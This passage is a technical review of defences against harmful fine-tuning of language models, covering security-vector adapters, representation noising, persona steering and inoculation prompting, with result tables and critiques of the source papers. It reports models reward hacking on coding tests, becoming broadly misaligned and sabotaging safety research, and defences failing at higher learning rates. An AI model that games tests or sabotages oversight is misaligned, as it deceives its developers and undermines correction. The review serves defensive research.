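The results were similar with very little harmful data. In the 2023 preprint, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat model on ten harmful examples. The harmful rate on the red-team instructions was 30% after direct fine-tuning and 0% with the adapter. When they mixed the ten examples with ProQA, the rates were 30% and 1%.

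The protected model can learn selectively from the obedient-agent conversations. When Zhou and colleagues asked it how to start shoplifting, it used the new name it had learned, "Absolutely Obedient Agent", but refused to help. This is a single example, though the harmful rate of 0% on that dataset supports it.

General ability declined only slightly. MMLU scores never fell by more than 0.35 points. The GSM score fell from 22.21 to 19.86 in the worst case, but it fell further, to 19.02, with direct fine-tuning on the same data. The drop grew with the amount of harmful data whether or not the adapter was attached, so the adapter probably did not cause it. Zhou and colleagues suggested in the preprint that either something else the model learned from the harmful data or the large number of training steps had weakened its reasoning. The protected model scored lower on GSM than the directly fine-tuned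 one only after training on ProQA alone, by 0.83 points.

On MT-Bench, the protected model scored 0.18 to 0.93 points lower than the original but higher than the directly fine-tuned model on every dataset. The gap between the two fine-tuned models was largest for ProQA alone, where direct fine-tuning lowered the score to 3.80. Training on 100 short bracketed answers evidently made the model much worse at conversation, and the adapter limited this damage even though the data contained nothing harmful.

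That benefit doesn't follow from the reasoning behind the method, because the adapter is supposed not to affect learning from harmless data. It may mean that the adapter slows learning in general. This would not show up on ProQA, since a model can memorise 100 short answers even if it learns somewhat more slowly. The mixtures are also easier than some real datasets because each example is either harmful or useful, unlike the examples in the French-language experiment by Riché and colleagues.

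### A weaker result on the base model

The base version of Llama-2 has no safety training, so Zhou and colleagues first trained it on 100 harmless examples to give it a safe starting point and teach it the chat format. They then fine-tuned it on LIMA, alone or mixed with harmful examples. The table gives the harmful rates on each test set, again with direct fine-tuning first and the security vector second.

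| Fine-tuning data | Red-team | CoNa | Controversial | Average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 20% / 17% | 25% / 11% | 10% / 10% | 18% / 12% | 5.51 / 5.77 |
| LIMA + 100 harmful | 74% / 22% | 42% / 29% | 47% / 22% | 54% / 24% | 5.40 / 5.69 |
| LIMA + 1,000 harmful | 78% / 24% | 58% / 27% | 47% / 22% | 61% / 25% | 4.99 / 5.53 |

With 100 harmful examples in the data, the security vector lowered the average harmful rate from 54% to 24%. The harmful examples don't account for all of that 24%, because direct fine-tuning on LIMA alone produced a rate of 18%. Zhou and colleagues describe the protected model as comparable to one fine-tuned directly on LIMA alone. They list as a limitation that a security vector isn't designed to change behaviour the model had before fine-tuning.

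A stricter comparison keeps the adapter attached in both cases. The rate was then 12% for LIMA alone and 24% with the 100 harmful examples, an increase of 12 percentage points. The increase in direct fine-tuning was 36 points, so by this measure the security vector prevented about two thirds of it.

How much the adapter blocked depended heavily on the test set. On the red-team instructions, which come from the same source as the adapter's training data, the 100 harmful examples added 54 points in direct fine-tuning and only 5 with the adapter. On CoNa they added 17 points in direct fine-tuning and 18 with the adapter. The protected model still had a lower rate on CoNa, but only because it had started lower after LIMA alone. With 1,000 harmful examples, the adapter reduced the increase on CoNa from 33 points to 16. Zhou and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, so some of this variation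 may be chance. Still, the adapter seems to protect best against the kind of harm it was trained on.

Security vectors did not impair learning overall. With 100 harmful examples in the data, the protected model scored 5.69 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.51 for a model fine-tuned directly on LIMA alone. It scored 45.77 on MMLU, close to the base model's 45.91, while direct fine-tuning on the mixture lowered MMLU to 42.95. GSM was slightly worse, at 10.99 with the adapter and 11.75 without it.

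### False answers and other models

In the hallucination experiments, the researchers used the adapter trained on wrong answers and tested the models on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The simpler of its two scores is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. This score doesn't use a judge model, so these results don't depend on how reliable GPT-3.5 is.

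The chat model scored 29.13 before fine-tuning. Direct fine-tuning on the 100 wrong answers lowered this to 21.41, while the model fine-tuned with the adapter scored 29.37. When the data also contained ProQA, the scores were 20.07 and 27.17, so the model still lost about two points with the adapter. Both models scored 100 on ProQA. The base model originally scored 24.96. Fine-tuning on wrong answers and LIMA lowered this to 22.88 without the adapter and raised it to 28.64 with it. The method therefore works on at least one undesired behaviour besides answering harmful requests.

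Results for Mistral and Qwen were similar to those for the Llama chat model. With 100 harmful examples, direct fine-tuning raised Mistral's harmful rate on the red-team instructions from 6% to 82%, while the rate with a security vector was 5%. For Qwen, direct fine-tuning raised the rate from 1% to 86%, while the rate with a security vector was 2%. Neither protected model lost more than 0.4 points on MMLU or 0.15 on MT-Bench. Zhou and colleagues did not train these models on a new task or test them with 1,000 harmful examples, and they did not try any larger models. Their paper still lists testing only Llama-2 as a limitation, which these results make out of date.

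### What the parts of the method contribute

Zhou and colleagues trained one adapter without the KL penalty, which is meant to preserve the model's ability to learn from unrelated text, and another without the final phase, which prepares the adapter for a changing backbone. They then used each adapter while fine-tuning the base model on LIMA with 100 harmful examples. The harmful scores are for the red-team instructions.

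| Version | Harmful score | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 4.20 | 5.40 | 42.95 |
| Full security vector | 1.97 | 5.69 | 45.77 |
| Without the KL penalty | 1.04 | 4.20 | 42.29 |
| Without the preparation phase | 2.66 | 5.20 | 45.28 |

Leaving out the KL penalty removed nearly all the harm, but the model learned much less about following instructions. Its harmful score was even lower than the 1.98 from direct fine-tuning on LIMA with no harmful data. The adapter apparently blocked much of what LIMA teaches, including the general willingness to comply that makes a model less safe. Choosing a version by harmful score alone would therefore select the one that is worst at the customer's task.

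Removing the preparation phase had a smaller effect, raising the harmful score from 1.97 to 2.66 and lowering the MT-Bench score by about half a point.

The harmful rates that Zhou and colleagues report for these experiments conflict with their main results. The ablation and the main table give the same average scores for direct fine-tuning and the full security vector, but the ablation gives rates of 58% and 29%, while the main table gives 74% and 22%. The 29% cannot be right, because if 29 of 100 answers scored 5 and the others at least 1, the average would be at least 2.16, not the reported 1.97. Their comparison with other defences contains another conflict, with 30% instead of 73% for the chat model after direct fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. All three odd figures also appear in the main table as results on CoNa, one of them for a different dataset, so copying errors are a likely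 cause. The rates quoted here for these models come from the main table, which is more consistent.

It is also unclear which adapter produced the results for the chat model, because the one Zhou and colleagues described in the preprint had no KL penalty. Of the protected chat model's 18 average harmful scores (six datasets and three test sets), 17 match to two decimal places in the preprint and the published paper. A retrained adapter would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly, so Zhou and colleagues probably kept most of the earlier results. If so, some of the zero rates come from an adapter trained without the penalty. Such an adapter protects better but interferes more with learning. This doubt doesn't apply to the results for the base model, Mistral and Qwen, which are new in the published version.

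Adapter size mattered only when there was a lot of harmful data. Zhou and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 8, 32 and 64 on the chat model. After 100 harmful examples, the harmful rate was 0% at every rank. After 1,000, it was 25% at rank 1, 10% at rank 8 and 0% at ranks 32 and 64. They think a larger adapter captures the harmful behaviour more fully and so generalises better. A weak adapter also leaves the model more to learn from each harmful example, which adds up over a longer run. They did not test more than 1,000 examples, so these experiments don't show how much harmful data a rank-64 adapter can withstand.

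### Comparison with other defences

Zhou and colleagues also compared security vectors with three other defences. "Safe replay" adds refusals of harmful requests to the fine-tuning data, and they used as many refusals as there were harmful examples. "Negated LoRA" trains an adapter on harmful data and subtracts it from the model's weights, at a strength the developer chooses. For the third defence, they adapted the noise used to make images unlearnable. They added noise to each word's numerical representation, and averaged this noise over all positions so that it would fit texts of any length.

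| Defence | Chat model, 100 harmful: harmful score | MT-Bench | Base model, LIMA + 100 harmful: harmful score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct fine-tuning) | 4.28 | 6.38 | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Safe replay | 2.41 | 6.61 | 3.74 | 5.31 |
| Negated LoRA, strength 0.3 | 1.23 | 6.02 | not tested | not tested |
| Negated LoRA, strength 0.5 | 2.46 | 1.17 | not tested | not tested |
| Unlearnable noise | 1.10 | 6.94 | 2.76 | 5.23 |
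| Security vector | 1.01 | 6.67 | 1.97 | 5.69 |

The security vector had the lowest harmful score in both settings. On purely harmful data, the noise did nearly as well and left the MT-Bench score at its original 6.94. The difference was clearer on the mixture, where a defence has to block harmful learning and allow the rest. Zhou and colleagues suspect that they had not found the best way to optimise noise for text.

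Subtracting the harmful adapter worked at a strength of 0.3 but reduced the model's ability somewhat. At 0.5 it severely degraded the model, lowering MT-Bench to 1.17 and MMLU from 45.79 to 38.02. The harmful score also rose, but only 2% of the answers scored 5, so the judge may have given middling scores to incoherent text.

Zhou and colleagues say that safe replay helps only slightly. That is fair for the mixture, but on purely harmful data replay lowered the score from 4.28 to 2.41. Qi and colleagues had found that adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues leaves out repairs made after fine-tuning, such as the single refusal that restored Llama 3 8B in later work by Zhang and colleagues.

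### Adapters trained on different data

To test how an adapter performs on unfamiliar harmful data, Zhou and colleagues trained another one on 100 examples from AdvBench. The requests in AdvBench vary, but the answers all start in much the same way, with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Answers in the Red Team dataset are much more varied.

The adapter trained on red-team examples protected the chat model against both kinds of data. Whether the model was fine-tuned on 100 red-team or 100 AdvBench examples, its harmful rate on both test sets was at most 1%. The AdvBench adapter protected completely against AdvBench data but only partly against red-team data. After fine-tuning on 100 red-team examples with this adapter, the model had a harmful rate of 29% on red-team instructions and 7% on AdvBench instructions, compared with 73% and 85% after direct fine-tuning.

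An adapter trained on AdvBench learns to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", so it may barely lower the loss on the many red-team answers that begin differently. This is an inference, because the researchers did not measure the loss. They recommend training the adapter on more varied examples.

The judge is a particular problem with AdvBench. Direct fine-tuning on AdvBench produced a harmful rate of 100% on its instructions, but the training answers can be just a sentence promising a tutorial. Yang and colleagues found that the judge's instructions lead GPT-4o to give such empty promises the maximum score. The 100% therefore shows that the model had stopped refusing, but not that it gave useful help with crimes.

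AdvBench and the Red Team dataset both contain requests for help with harmful acts, so switching between them is a fairly mild test. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples with the adapter for false answers attached, and the harmful score was only slightly lower than with direct fine-tuning. The adapter for harmful behaviour likewise gave little protection against false answers. They list as a limitation that a security vector may work less well when the fine-tuning data differs greatly from the data used to train it.

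A higher learning rate can also weaken the protection. In a test reported only in the preprint, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on ProQA and 100 harmful examples at several learning rates, then tested it on 20 red-team instructions. The adapter protected the model at most of these rates. At 0.005, five times the rate used to train the adapter, the model became more harmful, though still much less so than with direct fine-tuning. An adapter trained at 0.005 restored the protection, which supports their explanation that the original adapter had not adapted to such large changes in the backbone. A provider sets the learning rate, so it could train an adapter to match. But with only 20 instructions, one answer changes the harmful rate by five percentage points, so the test gives only a rough idea of where protection starts to fail.

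## Security vectors at higher learning rates

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) gave security vectors a harder test, with more harmful data and three learning rates. They included security vectors as a comparison for their own defence, representation noising.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm, such as animal abuse and violent crime. Each run made one pass over the data. They then asked the model 300 new questions, and a small classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be harmful. They had trained the classifier on about 330,000 BeaverTails pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The table gives the average scores. The original model scored 0.05.

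| Learning rate | Harmful examples | No defence | Security vector | Representation noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

At the lowest learning rate, the security vector prevented about 95% of the increase in harmfulness, even with 10,000 examples. At the highest rate, it prevented 32% of the increase with 1,000 examples and only 10% with 10,000.

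These learning rates are not extreme. The undefended model still wrote fluently after training at 10⁻⁴ and became incoherent only at 5 × 10⁻⁴. Rosati and colleagues also used 8 × 10⁻⁵ to teach the same model harmless tasks, such as turning descriptions of video games into structured data. A provider could therefore have good reason to train at a rate where the security vector hardly worked.

The results for toxic text were less severe. The researchers trained the model for four passes on 351 toxic continuations of short prompts and scored its output with Perspective API, a tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. From the lowest learning rate to the highest, the scores were 0.40, 0.74 and 0.71 without a defence and 0.16, 0.36 and 0.35 with a security vector. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 0.24 and 0.17, even though removing the adapter at that point leaves the original model. A difference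 of that size may be noise, but the gap at the two higher rates is much larger.

### What the retest changed

Rosati and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method, based on the 2023 preprint. They trained the adapter for one pass over 10,000 harmful examples, using only the ordinary loss on harmful answers. They left out the phase that prepares the adapter for a changing backbone, because the preprint did not explain it in enough detail. Their version also had no KL penalty, which Zhou and colleagues added only in the published paper.

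Omitting the KL penalty and the preparation phase probably had opposite effects. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the adapter blocked more harm without the penalty and less without the preparation phase. That phase should matter most at high learning rates, where the backbone changes fastest, so the full method might have done better in the retest. The phase is not a complete remedy, though. Zhou and colleagues used it in the preprint, and their adapter still protected less well at five times the learning rate used to train it.

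In another respect the test was easy for security vectors, because Rosati and colleagues trained the adapter on the same examples they later used to attack the model. Unfamiliar data therefore can't explain the failure, although it is unclear how closely the adapter fitted these examples after one pass through them. In practice, a provider would not have the customer's harmful data in advance.

The learning rates in the two papers are not directly comparable because the optimisers differ. Zhou and colleagues used Adafactor with a rate of 0.001, about twelve times the highest rate in the retest by Rosati and colleagues, who used Adam. Adafactor, as Shazeer and Stern designed it, can multiply each step by the typical size of the weights in a matrix. For weights of around 0.02, a rate of 0.001 then gives steps of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, smaller than in any of the retest's runs. Without this scaling,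 the steps would be about 0.001. A provider can't work out a safe learning rate from either paper and would have to test the adapter with its own optimiser and settings.

The harm scores also differ, because the classifier's average rises even when answers are only partly harmful, unlike the harmful rate that Zhou and colleagues used. Rosati and colleagues compared their classifier with a GPT-4o-mini judge on the 1-to-5 scale, where the original model averaged 1.23 and the undefended model averaged 4.27 after the strongest attack. The classifier and judge scores were well correlated (0.77), so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.05 to 0.66. The smaller differences are less certain, because the main results come from a single random seed.

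The retest shows that training an adapter to predict harmful answers is not enough to protect a model at every practical learning rate. It does not show where the full method would fail. It also does not show whether a model trained with this simpler adapter would still learn a useful task, because Rosati and colleagues tested harmless learning only for their own defence.

### Why larger steps may wear away the protection

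One explanation is that large steps change the backbone so much that the frozen adapter no longer fits it. The adapter's matrices stay the same, but their input comes from earlier layers, which fine-tuning changes. The loss on harmful data then goes up, and the backbone learns from that data. This would also explain why Zhou and colleagues could restore the protection by retraining the adapter at the higher rate.

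Another possibility is that small harmful updates add up. Two of the runs in the retest help separate these explanations. With a batch size of 8, the long run took 1,250 steps to pass once over 10,000 examples, and the short run took 125 steps to pass once over 1,000. Adam typically moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate at each step, so the long run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ could move a parameter nearly four times as far in total as the short run at 8 × 10⁻⁵. Both runs raised the undefended model's score to 0.74. With the security vector, however, the long run with small steps ended at 0.08 and the short run with large steps at 0.52.

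This comparison suggests that the size of each step matters more than the total distance, as expected if large steps disrupt the adapter, but it is based on only two runs. Accumulation may still contribute, since ten times as much data raised the score by a further 0.14 at both higher rates.

The retest also used only harmful data, so when Adam rescaled the gradients, there were no harmless examples to keep the harmful share of each update low.

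The later words of harmful answers, which the adapter can't predict exactly, may matter too. Learning them should do little harm if the model still opens with a refusal and then stops, but it may not stop. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model directly on harmful examples. They then looked at 32 requests for which the model still had at least a 0.9 probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 cases, it began by refusing and then produced harmful content. If a security vector mainly protects the opening, heavy training on the rest of the answer could have a similar effect.

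### A rerun on newer models

*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested security vectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The customer's task was school mathematics, with 1,000 training examples and varying shares of harmful data. The provider's harmful examples came from a different dataset than the customer's, which made this part of the test more realistic than Rosati and colleagues' test. The table gives the results for Llama-3, averaged over three runs. Harmfulness is the percentage of answers to BeaverTails questions that a classifier rated harmful.

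| Harmful share of data | Harmfulness, direct fine-tuning | Harmfulness, security vector | Maths accuracy, direct fine-tuning | Maths accuracy, security vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| 10% | 75.2% | 22.1% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| 50% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| 100% | 81.0% | 23.9% | – | – |

With the security vector, the harmful rate was about 24% whether the training data contained no harmful examples or only harmful ones, so the vector apparently blocked almost everything the harmful examples would have taught. That 24% must come mostly from the original model or from training on mathematics.

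With 10% harmful data, the method also lowered the harmful rate from 59.1% to 6.5% on Gemma and from 72.2% to 16.9% on Qwen, with slightly higher maths accuracy than direct fine-tuning. On Llama-3, another defence, LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal features, produced less harm and better maths results than this method, but on Qwen it left the harmful rate at 71.0%.

In their main experiments, Ham and colleagues vary the task, the model, and the amount and share of harmful data, but not the learning rate. The results are good evidence that security vectors work on newer models, but they don't show whether the vectors work at higher learning rates, which is the question the retest raised.

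Ham and colleagues also measured how harmful training changes the gradients. They estimated a "safety direction" from the weight changes that safety training produces, then checked how strongly new examples pushed Llama-3 against it. Both harmful examples and mathematics problems pushed the safety-trained model against this direction, but the push was close to zero for both in a copy that already complied with harmful requests. Gradients from the mathematics problems kept roughly their usual size and direction in the upper layers, so the model could still learn the task.

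This may explain why security vectors also reduce the damage from harmless data. However, Ham and colleagues measured safety in the layers where the contrast was clearest and compared two fixed models, so the result does not show what happens after large updates.

Their own removable adapter resembles a security vector without the KL penalty. With 10% harmful data, it lowered Llama-3's harmful rate to 18.0% and raised maths accuracy to 75.4%, compared with 21.7% and 72.2% for a security vector. Dropping the penalty had badly reduced learning in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used general instruction-following. Following general instructions is much more like complying with a harmful request than doing maths is, so an adapter may interfere with it more.

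The amount of harmful data used to train the adapter also mattered. An adapter trained on 100 examples, the number Zhou and colleagues used, made Llama-3 answer harmfully only 23.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one trained on 500. The weaker adapter leaves the backbone much more harmful behaviour to learn, so 100 examples may be too few for some newer models.

### Defences built into released weights

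Representation noising addresses a harder problem than security vectors do. It is meant for an attacker who has the weights and runs the training, so the protection has to be in the model's own parameters before release. Rosati and colleagues train the model to minimise

L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. L_noise measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. Representation noising tries to remove the information the model would need to learn harmful answers, whereas a security vector makes those answers easy to predict.

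Representation noising kept the harmfulness score at or below 0.13 in all six question-answering runs, with almost no loss on general tests. However, the model fully answered only 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

The defence also failed under heavier training. With 10,000 examples, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised the score to 0.74, and at 8 × 10⁻⁵ a second pass over the data was enough to defeat the defence. When Rosati and colleagues built the defence with two other random seeds, a single pass at the lower rate raised the score to 0.75 and 0.77, according to their table, although they count only one of these as a failure in their text. A defence built on BeaverTails also failed against 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions.

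Defences of this kind remained unreliable in 2026. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, point to later studies in which most of them failed under higher learning rates or more harmful data. Their method, SEAM, makes the gradients from harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions, so that training on harmful data damages the model's general abilities. They report that the model stays safe under weak attacks and becomes unusable under strong ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a long harmful fine-tuning run, records how the parameters moved, and trains the model to stay safe when that movement is added to its weights. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B where the attacker could change every parameter, PATCHER lowered the success rate of harmful requests in all nine comparisons,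 but the rate still ranged from 16% to 71%. An older defence, TAR, did worse than no defence in every comparison.

PATCHER's theoretical analysis favours simulating about as many training steps as the real attack will take. The preparation phase that Zhou and colleagues used for security vectors simulates only a few backbone updates, while the longer runs in the retest took more than a thousand. Simulating more updates might help the adapter keep working as the backbone changes, though this is an inference from a different kind of defence.

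## Steering vectors and learned tokens used only in training

A removable add-on can be much smaller than a LoRA adapter. Preventative steering uses one vector of a few thousand numbers, and inoculation prompting uses a sentence of ordinary English. Like security vectors, both supply the undesired behaviour during fine-tuning and are then removed.

### Adding a trait vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors*, a paper on traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The method needs a direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Grant and colleagues followed the same recipe to find one. They prompt a model to answer questions in an "evil" persona and then in the opposite persona, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit. They run both sets of answers through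 the model they want to protect, average the activations over all answer tokens, and subtract:

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

This gives one vector for each layer. During fine-tuning, they add the vector at a single layer, at every token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's normal output and α is the steering strength.

The vector supplies some of the shift along v that evil training data calls for, so training has less to add. If it supplies more than that, training pushes the activations back the other way. Because the same αv is added at every token, the chain rule links this push to the loss L:

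dL/dα = Σₜ ⟨∇ₕₜ L, v⟩

The left side is the change in loss as steering gets stronger. The right side adds up, over all tokens t, the component of the loss gradient along v. While this sum is negative, more of the trait would lower the loss, so training pushes the model towards the trait, and once the sum is positive, training pushes the model away from it. On intensely evil data, Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at a strength of about 0.75. Steering beyond that point can protect a model while raising the loss, because a positive sum means both that the loss rises with more steering and that training pushes away from the trait.

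Training with the steering vector still affects the model's activations after the vector is removed. After training at a strength of 2, they were 7.0 units further from the evil direction than the original model's, whereas direct fine-tuning had moved them 5.7 units towards it.

### What steering prevents and what it costs

Grant and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers for evil from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on moderately evil data raised the score to 34.3 without steering, but only to 1.3 with steering at a strength of 2. Intensely evil data raised it to 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the protection depends on the vector's direction.

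Steering at high strengths also blocks useful learning. To test this, the researchers rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, so that the model could learn a harmless habit along with the harmful one. The directly fine-tuned model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for the model steered at a strength of 2. At strengths of 3 and above, steering prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. A developer whose training examples combine useful and harmful behaviour would therefore have to accept some of the harmful trait or lose much of the useful learning.

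Steering can also help when a model behaved harmfully before fine-tuning, whereas security vectors are not designed to change existing behaviour. When Grant and colleagues trained an already evil model on more evil data, its evil score was 61 points lower with steering than with direct fine-tuning.

The method works less well for some traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, after which the models showed the trait in 89 to 100% of tests. The table shows how much of the trait remained after steering at a strength of 3. The last column shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, succeeded after fine-tuning on hallucinated answers without and with steering.

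| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector barely reduced hallucination on Llama, yet it restored most refusals on all three models. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to weaken refusals by itself, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mainly counteracts this. The sycophancy vector had small effects on refusals, which were good on some safety tests and bad on others. On Llama, it raised the HarmBench rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

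General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths. This agrees with follow-up experiments by Chen and Arditi, who recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores. But MMLU scores would not show the loss of a new habit, such as writing in capitals.

Tang and colleagues also tried the alternative, subtracting the vector every time the model answers, and got every trait below 6%. Answers stayed coherent except in the hallucination test on Llama, where the coherence score fell to 40%. But they steered the original models, which had never learned the traits from fine-tuning, so the comparison favours this method. The steering also has to stay on for as long as the model is in service.

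### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting replaces the steering vector with a prompt telling the model to misbehave. It attaches nothing to the model, so it works even through a commercial fine-tuning interface. Two teams published the method in October 2025 under the same main title.

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's test without doing the task. They trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on Python problems whose solutions only returned the answer to the one test case shown. The inoculation prompts asked for this behaviour, for example "Your code should only work on the provided test case". After training, they removed the instruction and tested the model's code on the shown case and two hidden ones.

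All four inoculation prompts reduced hacking and increased correct solutions compared with direct fine-tuning. With two of them, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution in the training data was a hack. It presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow the format from those solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding C#, worked much worse.

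Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt could separate two habits that always appear together. They trained models on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the inoculation prompt was an instruction to always respond in Spanish. When they then tested the model on new questions with a request to be concise, it answered in English and in capital letters 75% of the time, although it had seen no such answer in training. Without the request to be concise, the 75% figure fell to 35%. Inoculating against capitals instead produced Spanish with normal capitalisation 96% of the time.

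The same team used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment. It worked for three datasets, including one of insecure code and one of odd tastes in art and music that contains nothing harmful. On GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced the rate of misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. This is useful if the developer wants that skill, but it means the prompt does not block everything harmful in the data.

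### Why stronger prompts tend to protect better

The mathematical model that Wichers and colleagues proposed works as follows. Let T₀ be how much of a trait the original model shows with no instruction, and Tₛ how much it shows with inoculation prompt s. Training with the prompt attached moves the trait to the level T* that the data rewards, so it changes by T* − Tₛ. If a fraction k of this change carries over when the prompt is gone, the trained model's level without the prompt is

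T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

With T₀ = 0, T* = 90 and k = 1, a prompt that raises the trait to 80 would leave it at 10 after training, and a prompt that raises it only to 20 would leave it at 70. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini on traits such as brevity and playfulness, k was usually close to 1.

The formula applies to desired traits too. When the data was both playful and brief, inoculating against brevity removed almost all of the brevity and kept most of the playfulness. When the data was both empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because an instruction to be playful had already made it more empathetic. Security vectors have the same problem when they change predictions on harmless text, so Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for such changes.

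The main experiments support the prediction, with exceptions. The correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well it protected the model was 0.90 for a false association in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both reward hacking on Mixtral and sycophancy on Gemma 2B. A developer can therefore compare prompts without training a model with each one, although the ranking is only a rough guide. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected much better against sycophancy than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

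The reward-hacking result on Qwen2 is harder to explain. None of the prompts made the untrained model hack, yet they still protected it during training. The researchers think this base model could not yet follow instructions. That would explain why the prompts had no effect before training, but not why they worked during it. The model may have learned to follow instructions early in the run. Preliminary results also suggest that protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model comes to process the prompt differently. A frozen adapter could also become less effective as training changes the backbone.

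### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

These experiments all used fixed training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from a reward, so an instruction to misbehave also changes the answers it trains on. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented this wider misalignment more reliably than the other remedies MacDiarmid's team tried. It did not stop the cheating, which the reward still encouraged. Anthropic has since used the method in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

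Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, five times per condition. Models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tried.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, without changing the later training. They first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Teaching a model that a behaviour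 is acceptable evidently does not replace having the prompt present during training.

### Giving a new token a meaning

A user can bring back the behaviour by typing something similar to an English inoculation prompt. Two papers from 2026 replace the prompt with a new token added to the model's vocabulary. The token has no meaning at first, so it cannot make bad behaviour less surprising, but Tan and colleagues had already shown that training can supply the meaning. In their experiment, "You are Alice" worked as an inoculation prompt against German only after they taught the model that "Alice" speaks German.

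O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach a model the meaning of a new token, which names a "quarantine" mode. They trained all 120 billion parameters of the base model Nemotron 3 Super on 300 million tokens of text about AI systems that misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text and then taught the model to chat. Finally, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 pieces of risky medical, financial and sports advice, using the system prompt to tell the model that quarantine mode was on. In four versions of this data, the answers also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English.

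When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the special documents. On wider tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless styles still carried over. However, an ordinary inoculation prompt prevented more of the risky advice, did about as well on the wider tests and preserved two of the four styles better.

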